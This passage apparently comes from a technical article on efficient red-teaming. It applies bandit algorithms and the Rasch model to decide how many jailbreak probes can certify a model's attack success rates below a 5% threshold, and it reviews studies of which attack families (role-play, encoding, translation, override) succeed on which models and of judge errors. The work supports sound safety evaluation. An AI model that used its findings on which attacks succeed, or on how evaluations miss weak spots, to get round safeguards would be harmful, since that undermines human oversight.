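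To fix this, the red team can change step 4 to compare each family's lowest upper limit with the 5% threshold instead of with another family's lower limit. It can then rule out a family when the average of that family's pseudo-rewards over a *reference family*'s results, plus the margin for sampling error, is below 5%. Families for which no reference family gives an upper limit below 5% take the place of the competitive arms and need their own probes.

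Pseudo-rewards suit this task because an all-clear needs only upper limits. They can't show that a family is weak, because an upper limit doesn't rule out a low true rate. Gupta and colleagues propose adding known lower limits as a future extension. A red team searching for a weak spot can still use borrowed limits to decide which families to skip, but it has to confirm the weak spot by probing the family itself.

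Other ways of exploiting correlation don't carry over so easily. Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen (2023), in *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification*, object that C-LUCB relies heavily on prior knowledge. Their algorithm needs none, because it pulls several arms on the same unit and learns from the results how the arms vary together. If two arms tend to rise and fall together, the difference between them varies little, and a few paired pulls show which is better. In their simplest example, one arm is better than another by a small amount ε. The number of pulls needed to find the better arm is proportional to 1/ε² when the arms are pulled separately, but stays about the same however small ε is when they are pulled in pairs.

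This works for comparisons between arms. But to rule out a weak spot, the red team has to compare a family's results with a fixed threshold of 5%, and subtracting a fixed number from those results doesn't make them vary less. Trying all 20 families on the same requests would show sooner which attack works best, but would not by itself prove sooner that all of them are below the threshold.

### Ninety-seven probes instead of 1,180

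Suppose the red team knows that family B succeeds on at most 2% of the requests where reference family A fails. It knows nothing about B on the requests where A succeeds, so it assumes that B could succeed on all of them. If A's success rate is a, then

B's success rate ≤ a + 0.02 × (1 − a) = 0.02 + 0.98a.

This is below 5% if a is below 0.03/0.98, or 3.06%. By the zero-success rule, the red team can show this with n straight failures on A, where

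n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0306) = 96.4,

so it needs 97 probes. These also rule out A, whose own success rate only has to be below 5%. If the same ceiling holds for the other 18 families, then 97 probes of one family replace 1,180 probes of 20.

The saving is even larger if the red team wants to publish a list of all the families it has ruled out. Separate tests would need a correction for multiple testing, which raises their total to 2,340 probes. The shorter test needs no correction because all 20 conclusions come from a single confidence limit. If the ceilings are correct, an entry on the list can be wrong only if A's success rate is at least 3.06%, and then the chance that all 97 probes fail is at most 5%. A safe model is also less likely to fail the shorter test by bad luck. If every family has a true success rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no success is 91% in 97 probes and 31% in 1,180.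 Allowing for one success on A takes 154 probes.

If the red team has a ceiling for only ten of the 19 other families, it probes A 97 times and each of the nine families without a ceiling 59 times, for a total of 628. An all-clear still needs no correction, because any weak family would have to pass either its own 59 probes or A's 97. But the red team has to decide before testing which family's results will count for which. C-LUCB picks the lowest of K limits after seeing the data, so a weak family has several chances to pass and each limit has to be stricter.

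C-LUCB's formula for the margin is also a poor fit. It covers any results between 0 and 1 and stays valid however often the tester checks them. With 20 families and a δ of 5%, bringing B below 5% would take about 6,500 straight failures on A, more than five times as many tests as it would take to test every family separately. The figure of 97 depends on using the exact calculation for yes/no results and choosing the number of tests in advance.

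The number of probes depends heavily on the ceiling:

| Ceiling on the other families where A fails | A's success rate must be below | Straight failures needed on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 4.04% | 73 |
| 2% | 3.06% | 97 |
| 3% | 2.06% | 144 |
| 4% | 1.04% | 287 |
| 4.5% | 0.52% | 571 |
| 5% or more | – | impossible |

At a ceiling of about 4.76%, testing A alone takes as many probes as testing all 20 families. Knowing how B does on the requests where A succeeds helps less. If the red team knew that B succeeds on at most 62% of those requests, it could reduce the 97 probes to 59, but no further, because it also has to rule out a weak spot in A.

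The best reference family is therefore one that succeeds on nearly every request where any other family does, because the others then rarely succeed where it fails. This will often be the strongest attack on the list. The plan works only if the model resists that attack too, which in the example means the attack's success rate must be below 3.06%.

The bound on B depends mostly on the 2% ceiling, which is an assumption. When a model is well defended, A fails on almost every request, so a ceiling on B's success rate where A fails covers almost all requests. Accepting the ceiling therefore means accepting that B's overall success rate is at most about 2%, and the 97 probes only show that few requests fall outside the ceiling. The families don't have to be correlated. If B succeeds on 1% of requests regardless of what A does, the ceiling is correct and the calculation is the same.

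Correlation doesn't guarantee a low ceiling either. Suppose B succeeds on every request where A does, but also on 6% of the requests where A fails. If A never succeeds on the tested model, B has a 6% success rate and is a weak spot. All 97 probes of A will fail, so the red team is certain to wrongly rule out B, although the plan allowed only a 5% chance of that mistake. More probes of A would not reveal it, because only probes of B can. Checking the 2% ceiling on the tested model would take more probes of B than ruling B out directly, so the red team has to get the ceiling from somewhere else, such as tests of other models or of the same model before its latest safety training.

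## What if all families depend on one hidden robustness level?

Pseudo-rewards relate the results of two families on the same request. Families' success rates can also be related because they all depend on how robust the tested model is. Suppose every model is either fragile or robust. Role-play succeeds on 30% of requests and encoding on 20% on a fragile model, compared with 3% and 1% on a robust one. Within each model, whether role-play works on a request may be unrelated to whether encoding does. Even so, a run of failed role-play probes suggests that the model is robust, and therefore that encoding rarely works on it either.

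The model's general robustness is a *latent factor*, a hidden quantity that makes the families' average success rates correlated. If the red team draws a new random request for each probe, correlations between results on single requests don't change the calculations.

The red team has to know in advance how the success rates depend on the latent factor. For example, it might know which types of model exist, the order of the families from weakest to strongest, or a formula with a few unknown numbers.

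### A few types of model

In a *latent bandit*, the algorithm is given how each arm's rewards are distributed in each of a few hidden states, but not which state it is in. *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an online service that has grouped past users by taste and has to find out which group a new user belongs to. For a red team, the states would be types of model, and a table would give each attack family's success rate for each type.

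Their basic algorithm works by elimination:

1. It keeps a list of the states that are consistent with the results so far.
2. It finds the highest expected payoff in the table for any of these states, and pulls the arm that would give it.
3. For each state, it adds up how far the actual payoffs fell short of the table's predictions on the pulls it based on that state. If the total is too large to be chance, it drops the state.

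Hong and colleagues prove that the payoff lost by not knowing the best arm grows with the square root of the number of states. For unrelated arms, this loss grows with the square root of the number of arms, so the table helps when there are many arms and few states.

A red team can use the same kind of elimination to clear a model. Suppose there are only two types of model. In the first, every attack family succeeds less than 5% of the time, and role-play succeeds 3% of the time. In the second, role-play succeeds 30% of the time. Nine role-play probes in a row would fail on a model of the second type only 4.0% of the time, so that result rules out the second type and clears all 20 families with nine probes instead of 1,180. A model of the first type passes this test 76% of the time. The saving comes almost entirely from assuming that no other types exist. If there were a third type, on which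 role-play succeeds 3% of the time and encoding 20%, a model of that type would usually pass the same test despite its weakness to encoding.

*Fast Treatment Personalization with Latent Bandits in Fixed-Confidence Pure Exploration* (Kinyanjui, Carlsson and Johansson, 2023) uses latent bandits to identify the best treatment for a patient with guaranteed confidence. In simulations of Alzheimer's disease, knowing the possible types of patient significantly shortened the search.

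*Latent Order Bandits* (Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson, 2026) requires less prior knowledge than a table of exact averages. It needs only the order of the arms in each state, and that order can be incomplete. In the paper's example, two people who rank every film in the same order, but differ in how freely they give five stars, would have to count as different states if exact averages were used. The paper's algorithm never pulls an arm that can't be the best in any state, and a red team can do the same with attack families. Suppose that, in every type of model, the most successful family is role-play, encoding or instruction override. Any weak spot then implies that one of these three is weak, so 59 probes of each, 177 in all, are enough for an all-clear.

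Assuming that a hidden state exists assumes little. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2024) prove in *Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Bandits* that a decision process is a latent bandit if reordering the pulls only reorders the results and a pull's result doesn't depend on what else the tester pulls. Even 20 unrelated families therefore have a hidden state, made up of 20 separate numbers, so a hidden state saves probes only if it is simpler than that.

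### Counting only the possible alternatives

If a latent factor links the rates, one family's rate may be unable to rise above 5% while the other 19 stay the same. The red team then doesn't have to rule that case out, so the minimum number of probes can fall.

Garivier, Ménard and Rossi (2017), in *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging*, prove a lower bound for arms whose averages are known to be in increasing order, and the same argument works for other known relations. For yes/no results, with C as before (2.65 at an error of 5%), the average number of probes is at least C/D, where

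D = max over w of [ min over alternatives of ( w₁ d(rate 1, alternative rate 1) + … + w₂₀ d(rate 20, alternative rate 20) ) ].

Here w lists the fraction of probes given to each family. An alternative is any set of rates that fits the known relation but would change the correct answer. For each w, the minimum finds the alternative that is hardest to tell from the truth. The maximum then finds the w whose hardest alternative is easiest to tell from the truth. *Gamification of Pure Exploration for Linear Bandits* (2020) turns this into an algorithm by treating it as a game between the tester, who chooses the arms, and an opponent, who chooses the alternative.

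Removing alternatives can only raise the minimum, so a correct constraint never increases the number of probes needed. Carlsson and colleagues use this to compare their setting with others. Knowing the exact averages in each state leaves fewer alternatives than knowing only the orders, which leaves fewer than knowing nothing, so the lower bound on probes never rises as more is known.

Suppose 20 families each have a 1% success rate. If the rates are unrelated, an all-clear takes at least 2,140 probes. If the red team knows that the 20 rates are always equal, it only has to rule out models on which every rate is 5% or more. A probe of any family is evidence against all of these models, so the minimum falls to 107 probes.

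The saving is smaller when one family is close to the 5% limit. With 19 families at 1% and one at 4%, the red team needs at least 4,390 probes if the families are unrelated. If it knows that the 4% family is always the strongest, it can skip the other 19, but it still needs at least 2,350 probes to show that this family is below 5%.

### Families in a known order

A higher dose of a drug is normally more toxic, so medical researchers can usually rank doses by toxicity before testing them. Garivier and colleagues study how to find the dose whose toxicity is closest to a target, with and without using this order. They simulated two problems with a permitted error of 10%. In the first, with six doses, an algorithm that used the order needed 483 samples on average, while the same algorithm without it needed 3,913. In the second, with three doses, the averages were 2,959 and 3,064.

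The lower bound explains the difference. In the first problem, the target was 1, and the two doses just above it had toxicities of 1.1 and 1.2. An algorithm that ignores the order has to rule out the possibility that the second dose is less toxic than the first, which takes many samples because the toxicities differ by only 0.1. An algorithm that uses the order needs no samples for this. In the second problem, the target of 1.55 was almost exactly halfway between two doses with toxicities of 1 and 2. The hardest alternative to rule out was that both toxicities were slightly higher, which would make the lower dose closer to the target. This alternative is consistent with the order, so knowing the order saved almost no samples.

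To give an all-clear, the red team needs to know only which attack family is the strongest, not how the others rank. If it is sure of that, 59 straight failed attacks from that family clear all 20 families.

The rest of the order becomes useful when the strongest family turns out to be a weak spot and the red team wants to know how far down the list the weak spots go. Cheshire, Ménard and Carpentier (2021), in *Problem Dependent View on Structured Thresholding Bandit Problems*, give a fixed-budget algorithm for this, a binary search that can correct its own mistakes:

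1. Sort the families from weakest to strongest. Probe the weakest, the middle and the strongest equally often.
2. If the observed rates cross the threshold between the weakest and the middle family, continue with that half of the list. If they cross between the middle and the strongest, continue with the other half.
3. If the threshold isn't between the observed rates at the two ends of the current range, an earlier step probably went wrong. Go back to the previous, wider range.
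4. Once the range has shrunk to two neighboring families, keep probing them, so that later results can still send the search back.

For unrelated arms, the chance of any wrong label shrinks roughly like exp(−T/H), where T is the number of pulls and H is the sum over all arms of 1/distance², with distance measured from the threshold. Cheshire and colleagues prove that, with a known order, this chance shrinks like exp(−TΔ²), where Δ is the smallest of those distances. For large budgets and up to constant factors, labeling every arm therefore takes no more pulls than labeling the one closest to the threshold. If all 20 families are equally far from the threshold, H is 20/Δ², so knowing the order could in principle save up to 95% of the probes.

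With a budget of 1,180 probes, however, the algorithm would take about 18 steps and probe each of the three families about 20 times per step, which is too few to distinguish a 1% success rate from 5%. On the other hand, the guarantee still holds if the red team lists some families in the wrong order, as long as every weak spot comes after every safe family.

### When a few numbers determine every success rate

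In a *linear bandit*, each arm has d known numbers, called features. The arm's average payoff is a weighted sum of its features, and all arms share the same unknown weights. A red team might score each family on how much it relies on disguising the request and how much on persuasion. With these two features, the team would have to learn two weights instead of 20 success rates.

The number of probes can then depend on d, the number of dimensions, because every probe helps to estimate weights that all the families share. If t probes are split equally among 20 unrelated families, the variance of each family's estimated rate is 20/t times the variance of a single result. In a linear bandit, the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, a classical result in experimental design, shows that the best division of t probes reduces every family's variance to at most d/t times the variance of a single result. With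 two dimensions, the same precision takes a tenth as many probes. If every family needs a feature of its own, d is 20 and no probes are saved.

Ochoa Rivera and Tewari (2024), in *Optimal Thresholding Linear Bandit*, present an algorithm that labels every arm of a linear bandit as above or below a threshold with guaranteed confidence. They adapted it from a method for finding the best arm that Jedra and Proutiere (2020) describe in *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits*. For a red team, it would work like this:

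1. Choose d families whose features differ enough that their success rates together determine all the weights.
2. After each probe, estimate the weights by least squares and use them to calculate every family's success rate, including those of families with no probes yet.
3. Check whether the probes so far leave some combination of the weights poorly measured. If so, probe the next of the d families from step 1. This prevents the algorithm from relying on a bad early estimate.
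4. Otherwise, work out how the probes should be divided if the current estimates were correct. The ideal division makes the uncertainty small compared with the distance from the threshold, for whichever family has the worst ratio. Probe the family that is furthest behind its ideal share.
5. For each family, square the estimated distance from the threshold and divide it by twice the variance factor of the estimate. Stop when the smallest of these values exceeds a limit, and label all the families.

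The algorithm is called Lazy Track-Threshold-and-Stop. It is lazy because it needs to recalculate the ideal division in step 4 only occasionally. The limit in step 5 grows with d and the confidence required, but it doesn't depend on the number of arms. Ochoa Rivera and Tewari prove that the stopping rule keeps the chance of a wrong answer at or below δ however the algorithm chooses arms. They also prove that for very small δ, the number of samples is within a constant factor of the minimum.

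They ran two sets of simulations. The first had one arm for each dimension, plus two arms close to the threshold on either side. In the second, all the arms had two features, and they discarded those whose averages were too close to the threshold.

| Dimensions | Arms | Average samples, Lazy Track-Threshold-and-Stop | Average samples, random choice of arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 45 | 86 |
| 5 | 7 | 69 | 266 |
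| 10 | 12 | 136 | 1,066 |
| 20 | 22 | 353 | 3,786 |
| 2 | 100 | 198 | 926 |
| 2 | 300 | 424 | 2,324 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 792 | 4,236 |

In the last row, the algorithm labeled 1,000 arms with 792 samples, so it never pulled at least 208 of them. That would be impossible if the arms were unrelated. The number of samples still quadrupled between 100 and 1,000 arms, probably because a larger random set is more likely to include some arms close to the threshold. The first four rows don't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions, because the number of arms increases along with it.

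Random choice, shown in the last column, also relied on the linear relation. It used the same estimates and stopping rule, so the comparison shows only how much it helps to choose arms well. Other ways of choosing did about as well in some cases. A rule from LinGapE, an earlier best-arm algorithm, needed 725 samples for the 1,000 arms.

Wu, Tsai and Lin (2024) study the fixed-budget version. Their algorithm, LinearAPT, combines Locatelli and colleagues' rule for choosing arms with estimates that use the linear relation. They emphasize that their error bound doesn't contain the number of arms, but it does contain H, which is a sum over all the arms. The bound is roughly exp(−T/(dH)), which is weaker than the one for unrelated arms, so it doesn't prove that the linear relation saves anything. Their simulations are better evidence. With 20 arms and five dimensions, LinearAPT made fewer errors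 than Locatelli and colleagues' original algorithm, but with 20 dimensions the original became competitive.

The features might come from records of earlier tests. Kausik and colleagues developed a method for learning a small set of shared dimensions from many short records, each from a different case. They also proved that this can be impossible, even with unlimited data, if whoever made the records chose actions based on the hidden state. A red team should therefore be careful with old tests in which the testers chose attacks based on what they already knew about the model's robustness.

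### An example with the Rasch model

A weighted sum describes success rates near zero poorly because it can easily become negative. The usual remedy is to use the weighted sum for the log-odds instead. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals 0 at 50%, −0.85 at 30% and −2.94 at 5%.

The *Rasch model* is the simplest model of this kind. In educational testing, it sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the student's ability minus the difficulty of the question. For attack families, it becomes

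log-odds of success = the family's offset − the model's robustness.

Suppose the red team knows the offsets, for example from tests of other models, so the only unknown is the robustness of the model it is testing. The difference between two families' log-odds is then the same on every model.

Now suppose a strong family succeeds on 30 of 100 probes. Its estimated log-odds are ln(30/70), or −0.85, with a standard error of √(1/30 + 1/70), or 0.22. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore −0.85 + 1.645 × 0.22, or about −0.49, which corresponds to a success rate of 38%. A family 3 units weaker has log-odds of at most −3.49, so its success rate is below about 3.0%. The red team has ruled it out without a single probe. (Three units are a large difference: the odds of success are 20 times lower.)

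The same 100 probes give a limit for every family with a known offset:

| Units weaker than the strong family | Estimated success rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 38% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 2.5 | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Any family at least 2.46 units weaker is below the 5% threshold. As with pseudo-rewards, the red team can list all these families as ruled out without a correction, because a single limit covers them all. But the 100 probes don't test the offsets. If the family in the example is really only 2 units weaker, its limit is 7.7%, and the strong family's results wouldn't reveal the error.

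The plan based on pseudo-rewards worked only if the reference family's success rate was below about 3%. Here the reference family succeeds 30% of the time, and testing it still rules out other families as weak spots. But the reference family is a weak spot, so a red team can't clear the model on any list that includes it. The team could avoid this by using a reference attack from outside the list, such as one that requires access to the model's internals that outsiders don't have.

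A high success rate makes a family more useful as a reference. In *Near Optimal Pure Exploration in Logistic Bandits* (2024), Ochoa Rivera and Tewari extend their approach to yes/no results whose log-odds are a weighted sum of features, and they measure each probe's contribution by its *Fisher information*. The Rasch model fits this form, with the offset and a constant as the two features and the weight on the offset fixed at 1. The Fisher information for the log-odds is p(1 − p), where p is the family's success rate. This is 0.21 for a family that succeeds 30% of the time and 0.02 for one that succeeds 2.1% of the time, so one probe of the first family gives about as much information as ten of the second.

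The structured lower bound gives a similar answer. If the true rates are 30% and 2.1%, showing that the weaker family's rate is below 5% takes at least 234 probes of that family, but only at least 28 of the stronger one. Those 28 also cover every other family that is at least 3 units weaker than the stronger one. Fisher information peaks at a 50% success rate, and a family that almost always succeeds is as uninformative as one that almost always fails. On a well-defended model, though, few families come near 50%, so the strongest is usually the best one to probe.

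The algorithm in this second paper, Log-TS, labels each arm as above or below a threshold. In simulations with two features, a 50% threshold and a permitted error of 10%, it needed 7,490 samples on average for 20 arms, while random choice with the same stopping rule needed 15,220. For 50 arms, the numbers were 16,150 and 94,470. Thousands of samples are a lot for two unknown weights, and the cautious stopping rule is probably part of the reason. Well-defended models would make this worse. The algorithm must be given the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) for any arm in advance, where p is the arm's success rate, and it may need more forced exploration when this value is high. The value is 4 at a success rate of 50%, about 100 at 1%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

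Testing a strong family gives useful limits on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Suppose the red team instead tests the weaker family and all 100 attacks fail. The upper limit on that family's success rate is then 2.95%, and the limit for the family 3 units stronger is 38%, which is far too high to rule it out as a weak spot. These limits are almost the same as before, but the result is unlikely, since a family with a 2.1% success rate fails 100 times in a row only 12% of the time.

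Ruling out a weak spot in a family 1 unit stronger than the reference takes 157 straight failures on the reference, or 423 if the family is 2 units stronger. Probing the stronger family directly takes only 59. If the red team doesn't know how much stronger a family is, or has never seen the attack before, probes of the reference put no limit on how often that family could succeed.

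## Do real attack success rates share a common cause?

All the shortcuts described so far need a relation between attack families that the red team knows before it starts testing. Whether real models obey such a relation is an empirical question, and a claim that success rates are "correlated" can mean three things:

- Models that are weak to one family tend to be weak to others.
- Different families succeed on the same harmful requests when they attack the same model.
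- If one family rarely succeeds on a model, another family can't succeed often on it either.

Only a ceiling of the last kind supports clearing a model, and even a very strong correlation across models doesn't provide one. Suppose role-play and encoding attacks have equal success rates on each of nine models, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. On a tenth model, role-play never succeeds and encoding succeeds 20% of the time. The correlation across the ten models is 0.98, but a red team that tests the tenth model only with role-play will wrongly clear it.

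### Are some models weak to everything?

Models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks on average. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, all OpenAI models. Every attack succeeded at least half the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and half of the attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B. If the attacks' success rates were unrelated, averaging over 30 of them would have evened out most of these differences, so something like general robustness does exist.

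Factor analysis is the usual way to find out whether one such quantity is enough. It estimates a small number of hidden scores that reproduce the correlations among many tests. Ten models are too few for a reliable factor analysis of 30 attacks. The closest large study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), analyzed the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks rather than on attack families. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fit the data poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

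That result is weaker evidence against a common cause than it seems, because some of the benchmarks have little to do with jailbreaks. One tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and the truthfulness factor was almost unrelated to the factor for strict refusals. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. But AdvBench, which also consists of harmful requests, belonged to a different factor, which had a correlation of 0.65 with the strict refusal factor.

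On all eight benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the Rasch model's assumption that robustness affects every item equally. Each item was a single request, and some were about ten times as sensitive to a model's overall score as others. If attack families also differ in sensitivity, the offsets between them change from model to model. Suppose a strong family succeeded 73% of the time on an earlier model and a weak family 12%, and the strong family succeeds 30% of the time on the tested model. With a fixed offset, the weak family's rate on the tested model would be 2.1%. If the weak family is only half as sensitive to robustness as the strong one, its rate would be 5.1%, which would make it a weak spot.

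### Predicting a model's susceptibility from a few probes

If robustness is mostly general, a few probes should be enough to place a new model among models that someone has already tested. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried this with 82 models from 24 providers and 2,622 probes. Their method makes a map of the models:

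1. Send the same probes to every model and convert each response into a list of numbers, using an embedding model that gives similar texts similar numbers.
2. Calculate how much each pair of models differs in its responses.
3. Place the models on a map, in this case with eight dimensions, so that models with similar responses are close together.
4. Predict a new model's attack success rate from its position on the map and the known rates of the other models.

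Helm and colleagues first made a separate map for each of 11 kinds of harm, such as hate speech and cybercrime, using 70 probes for each. Kinds of harm whose attack texts had similar meanings also produced similar maps, with a correlation of 0.649 between the distances in meaning and the distances between maps. Harmless probes predicted attack success about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. This suggests that models differ in how they respond in general, even when nobody asks for anything harmful.

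For the prediction test, they repeatedly split the 79 models with complete responses into 50 known models and 29 new ones. With five probes of each new model, a Rasch model missed the true overall success rate by 12.5 percentage points on average. Combining the map, the Rasch model and the success rate observed in the five probes reduced the average error to 10.8 points. They also tried to detect the most susceptible quarter of the models. With 50 probes, about 98% fewer than the full set, combining the map and the observed rate gave a score of 0.94, where a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing about 0.25.

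However, the map contributes little to the 98% saving, because a random sample of 50 probes is enough for a fair estimate of an overall average, whether or not success rates are correlated. At 50 probes, the combined estimate gave 84% of the weight to the success rate observed on the new model, and adding the map reduced the average error by only 0.3 points, compared with 5.2 points at five probes.

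An all-clear also needs an upper bound on the success rate for each family, which an overall average can't provide. An average error of 10.8 points is more than twice the 5% threshold. Helm and colleagues sorted their probes by what the attacker asks for, not by how the attack works, so the similarity between their categories isn't evidence that success rates for role-play attacks predict those for encoding attacks. Well-defended models may also have few useful neighbors on the map. When Helm and colleagues grouped all 82 models, 67 fell into one cluster, while a cluster of models with unusually low success rates had only three.

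### The MLCommons results

The benchmark from Maple and colleagues sorts attacks by mechanism and reports results for 11 attacks on eight open-weight systems. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack. Role-play and template attacks averaged 35.7%, and attacks that place the request inside a structured format reached 32.8%. Encoding, direct override and two kinds of small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%.

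These rates are averages over all eight systems, so they can't show whether systems that are more vulnerable to one attack family also tend to be more vulnerable to others. Role-play and structured formats would have the same averages whether they both succeeded on the same four systems or each succeeded on a different four. Maple and colleagues withhold each system's results by attack category, partly because they can't yet give reliable margins of error.

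The published totals for each system suggest a second cause besides robustness. Three of the larger systems (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognized the form of a jailbreak and refused because of it, or they may have failed to understand some of the transformed requests. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for this kind of attack. A less capable model can't decode the request and gives a harmless answer, while a more capable one decodes it and may comply unless its safety training covers the encoding. Greater capability could then make encoding attacks more successful without doing the same for role-play. In that case, a weak result for encoding might not reflect robustness at all.

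### How a judge can create or hide correlation

When the same judge scores every attack family, its mistakes can make unrelated families look related. Suppose role-play and encoding attacks never succeed on either of two models, but the judge marks 10% of the first model's safe replies as successes and 1% of the second's. Both families then appear to succeed 10% of the time on the first model and 1% on the second, as if the first model were less robust in general.

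Real judges disagree by much more than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model, and scored the responses in three ways. Attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword judge, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase. The rate was 2.7% when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

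The choice of judge also changes how strongly the attacks' success rates seem to correlate. With the keyword judge, seven of the eight attacks had their highest success rate on Vicuna-7B, the next highest on Qwen3-8B and the lowest on Llama 2-7B, as they would if one hidden robustness level determined every attack's success rate. Six attacks followed this order with the language model judge, and only four did with a third judge, a fine-tuned classifier.

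That classifier also shows how a judge can hide a correlation. It recorded no successes on any model for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while the language model judge counted 37.3% of the same attack's attempts as successes. When a family has the same success rate on every model, its correlation with other families can't be calculated.

Scoring methods may have influenced the factor analysis too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used each benchmark's own judge, and the two benchmarks that define their third factor are the only two they scored by matching text strings. They interpret this factor as sensitivity to harm in context, but it could partly reflect the two benchmarks' shared scoring method.

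A red team can't easily correct for such errors, because they depend on the kind of response. Compared with human labels, the MLCommons judge marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe. If those rates applied to every response in the benchmark, the judge would have marked at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if all were safe, but it marked only 18.7%. It must therefore make far fewer errors on some responses, probably plain refusals, than on others. A model that refuses in an unusual style could get a high attack success rate on every family just because the judge mislabels its refusals.

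A correlation is more believable if it appears under several judges. Helm and colleagues scored the same 79 models with a keyword judge and a language model judge, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of overall success rates. The ranking of models was therefore mostly the same under both judges, but the absolute rates differed, and a 5% threshold depends on the absolute rates.

### Do attacks succeed on the same requests?

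The plan to replace 1,180 probes with 97 assumed that a second attack family rarely succeeds on requests where the reference family fails. Some relevant data come from tests of different versions of one attack, whose successes should overlap more than those of attacks from different families. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested an attack that a language model writes and refines over several rounds. The tests used three templates, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority, on the same 100 requests.

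If the templates always succeeded on the same requests, using all three would achieve no more than the best one alone. If their successes were unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds would follow from multiplying the three failure rates. The observed results are close to the second case:

| Model and rounds | Success rates of the three templates | At least one succeeds, if they overlap completely | At least one succeeds, if unrelated | Observed |
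|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one round | 19%, 17%, 24% | 24% | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, three rounds | 53%, 55%, 69% | 69% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one round | 28%, 31%, 35% | 35% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three rounds | 61%, 64%, 75% | 75% | 96% | 93% |

Chance probably makes the overlap look smaller than it is, since a second attempt with the same template might also succeed on different requests. Even so, these results would make poor pseudo-rewards. In one round against Mistral-7B, the authority template failed on 76 requests, and at least one of the other two succeeded on 24 of them. One of those two templates must therefore have succeeded on at least 12 of the 76, or 16%, far above the 2% ceiling in the 97-probe plan. (Both models are small and easy to attack, so the overlap could be different on a well-defended one.)

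Success rates also vary within a family, so it is unclear which rate a relation between families should predict. The same paper tested 36 configurations of an encoding attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The average success rate was 2.7%, the best configuration reached 17%, and at least one configuration succeeded on 43% of the requests. A red team that picks configurations at random could correctly rule out this family as a weak spot at a 5% threshold, even though an attacker who knows the best configuration succeeds 17% of the time. Any measured relation between encoding and role-play would also depend on which configurations the testers used.

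### Evidence from inside the models

Attacks with different success rates may still exploit the same internal weakness. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found early evidence of this in four chat models. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between requests with and without the jailbreak, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. The directions for different types were fairly similar, with most cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

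They then took attacks that had succeeded and subtracted one type's direction from the model's activity while it processed them. This blocked most attacks of other types as well. The average success rate fell from 100% to 14% or less, whichever type the direction came from. Subtracting a random direction lowered it to between 57% and 71%, depending on the model.

This is good evidence for a shared mechanism, but a shared mechanism doesn't imply similar success rates. In the same study, attacks that add an optimized string of characters succeeded 86% of the time on Vicuna 13B and 13% on MPT 7B, though Ball and colleagues lacked the computing power to optimize the strings further for MPT 7B. An attack based on formatted examples succeeded 93% of the time on Vicuna 13B and 99% on MPT 7B. An attack has to reach the shared weakness to exploit it, and how often it does so depends on the attack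 as well as the model.

Other internal evidence concerns similarities between models rather than between attack families. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests on 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak that worked well on one model was more likely to work on another if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. This similarity seems to be a cause of the transfer, since jailbreaks transferred better between two models after one was trained to imitate the other's answers to harmless prompts. A red team could use this result to decide which earlier tests to consult and which attacks to try first, but it gives no reason to skip encoding attacks because role-play attacks have failed.

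Personas provide a more direct test of whether a model has one robustness level. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacks fixed and changed only the personality that the system prompt gave the model. On Llama-2-7B, a conscientious persona raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, but raised another's by only four percentage points and left a third's unchanged. In the Rasch model, a rise from 2% to 58% means the model lost 4.2 units of robustness, which would raise an attack family's success rate from 10% to 88%. The other two attacks' rates should therefore have risen a lot too, unless they started very close to 0% or 100%.

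Park and colleagues nevertheless found that a single internal direction related to refusals strongly predicted which attacks succeeded. These findings are compatible because the position along that direction can depend on the combination of attack, persona and model. A latent bandit, by contrast, needs a hidden state that stays the same while the red team switches from one attack family to another.

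### Does a low rate on one family put a ceiling on others?

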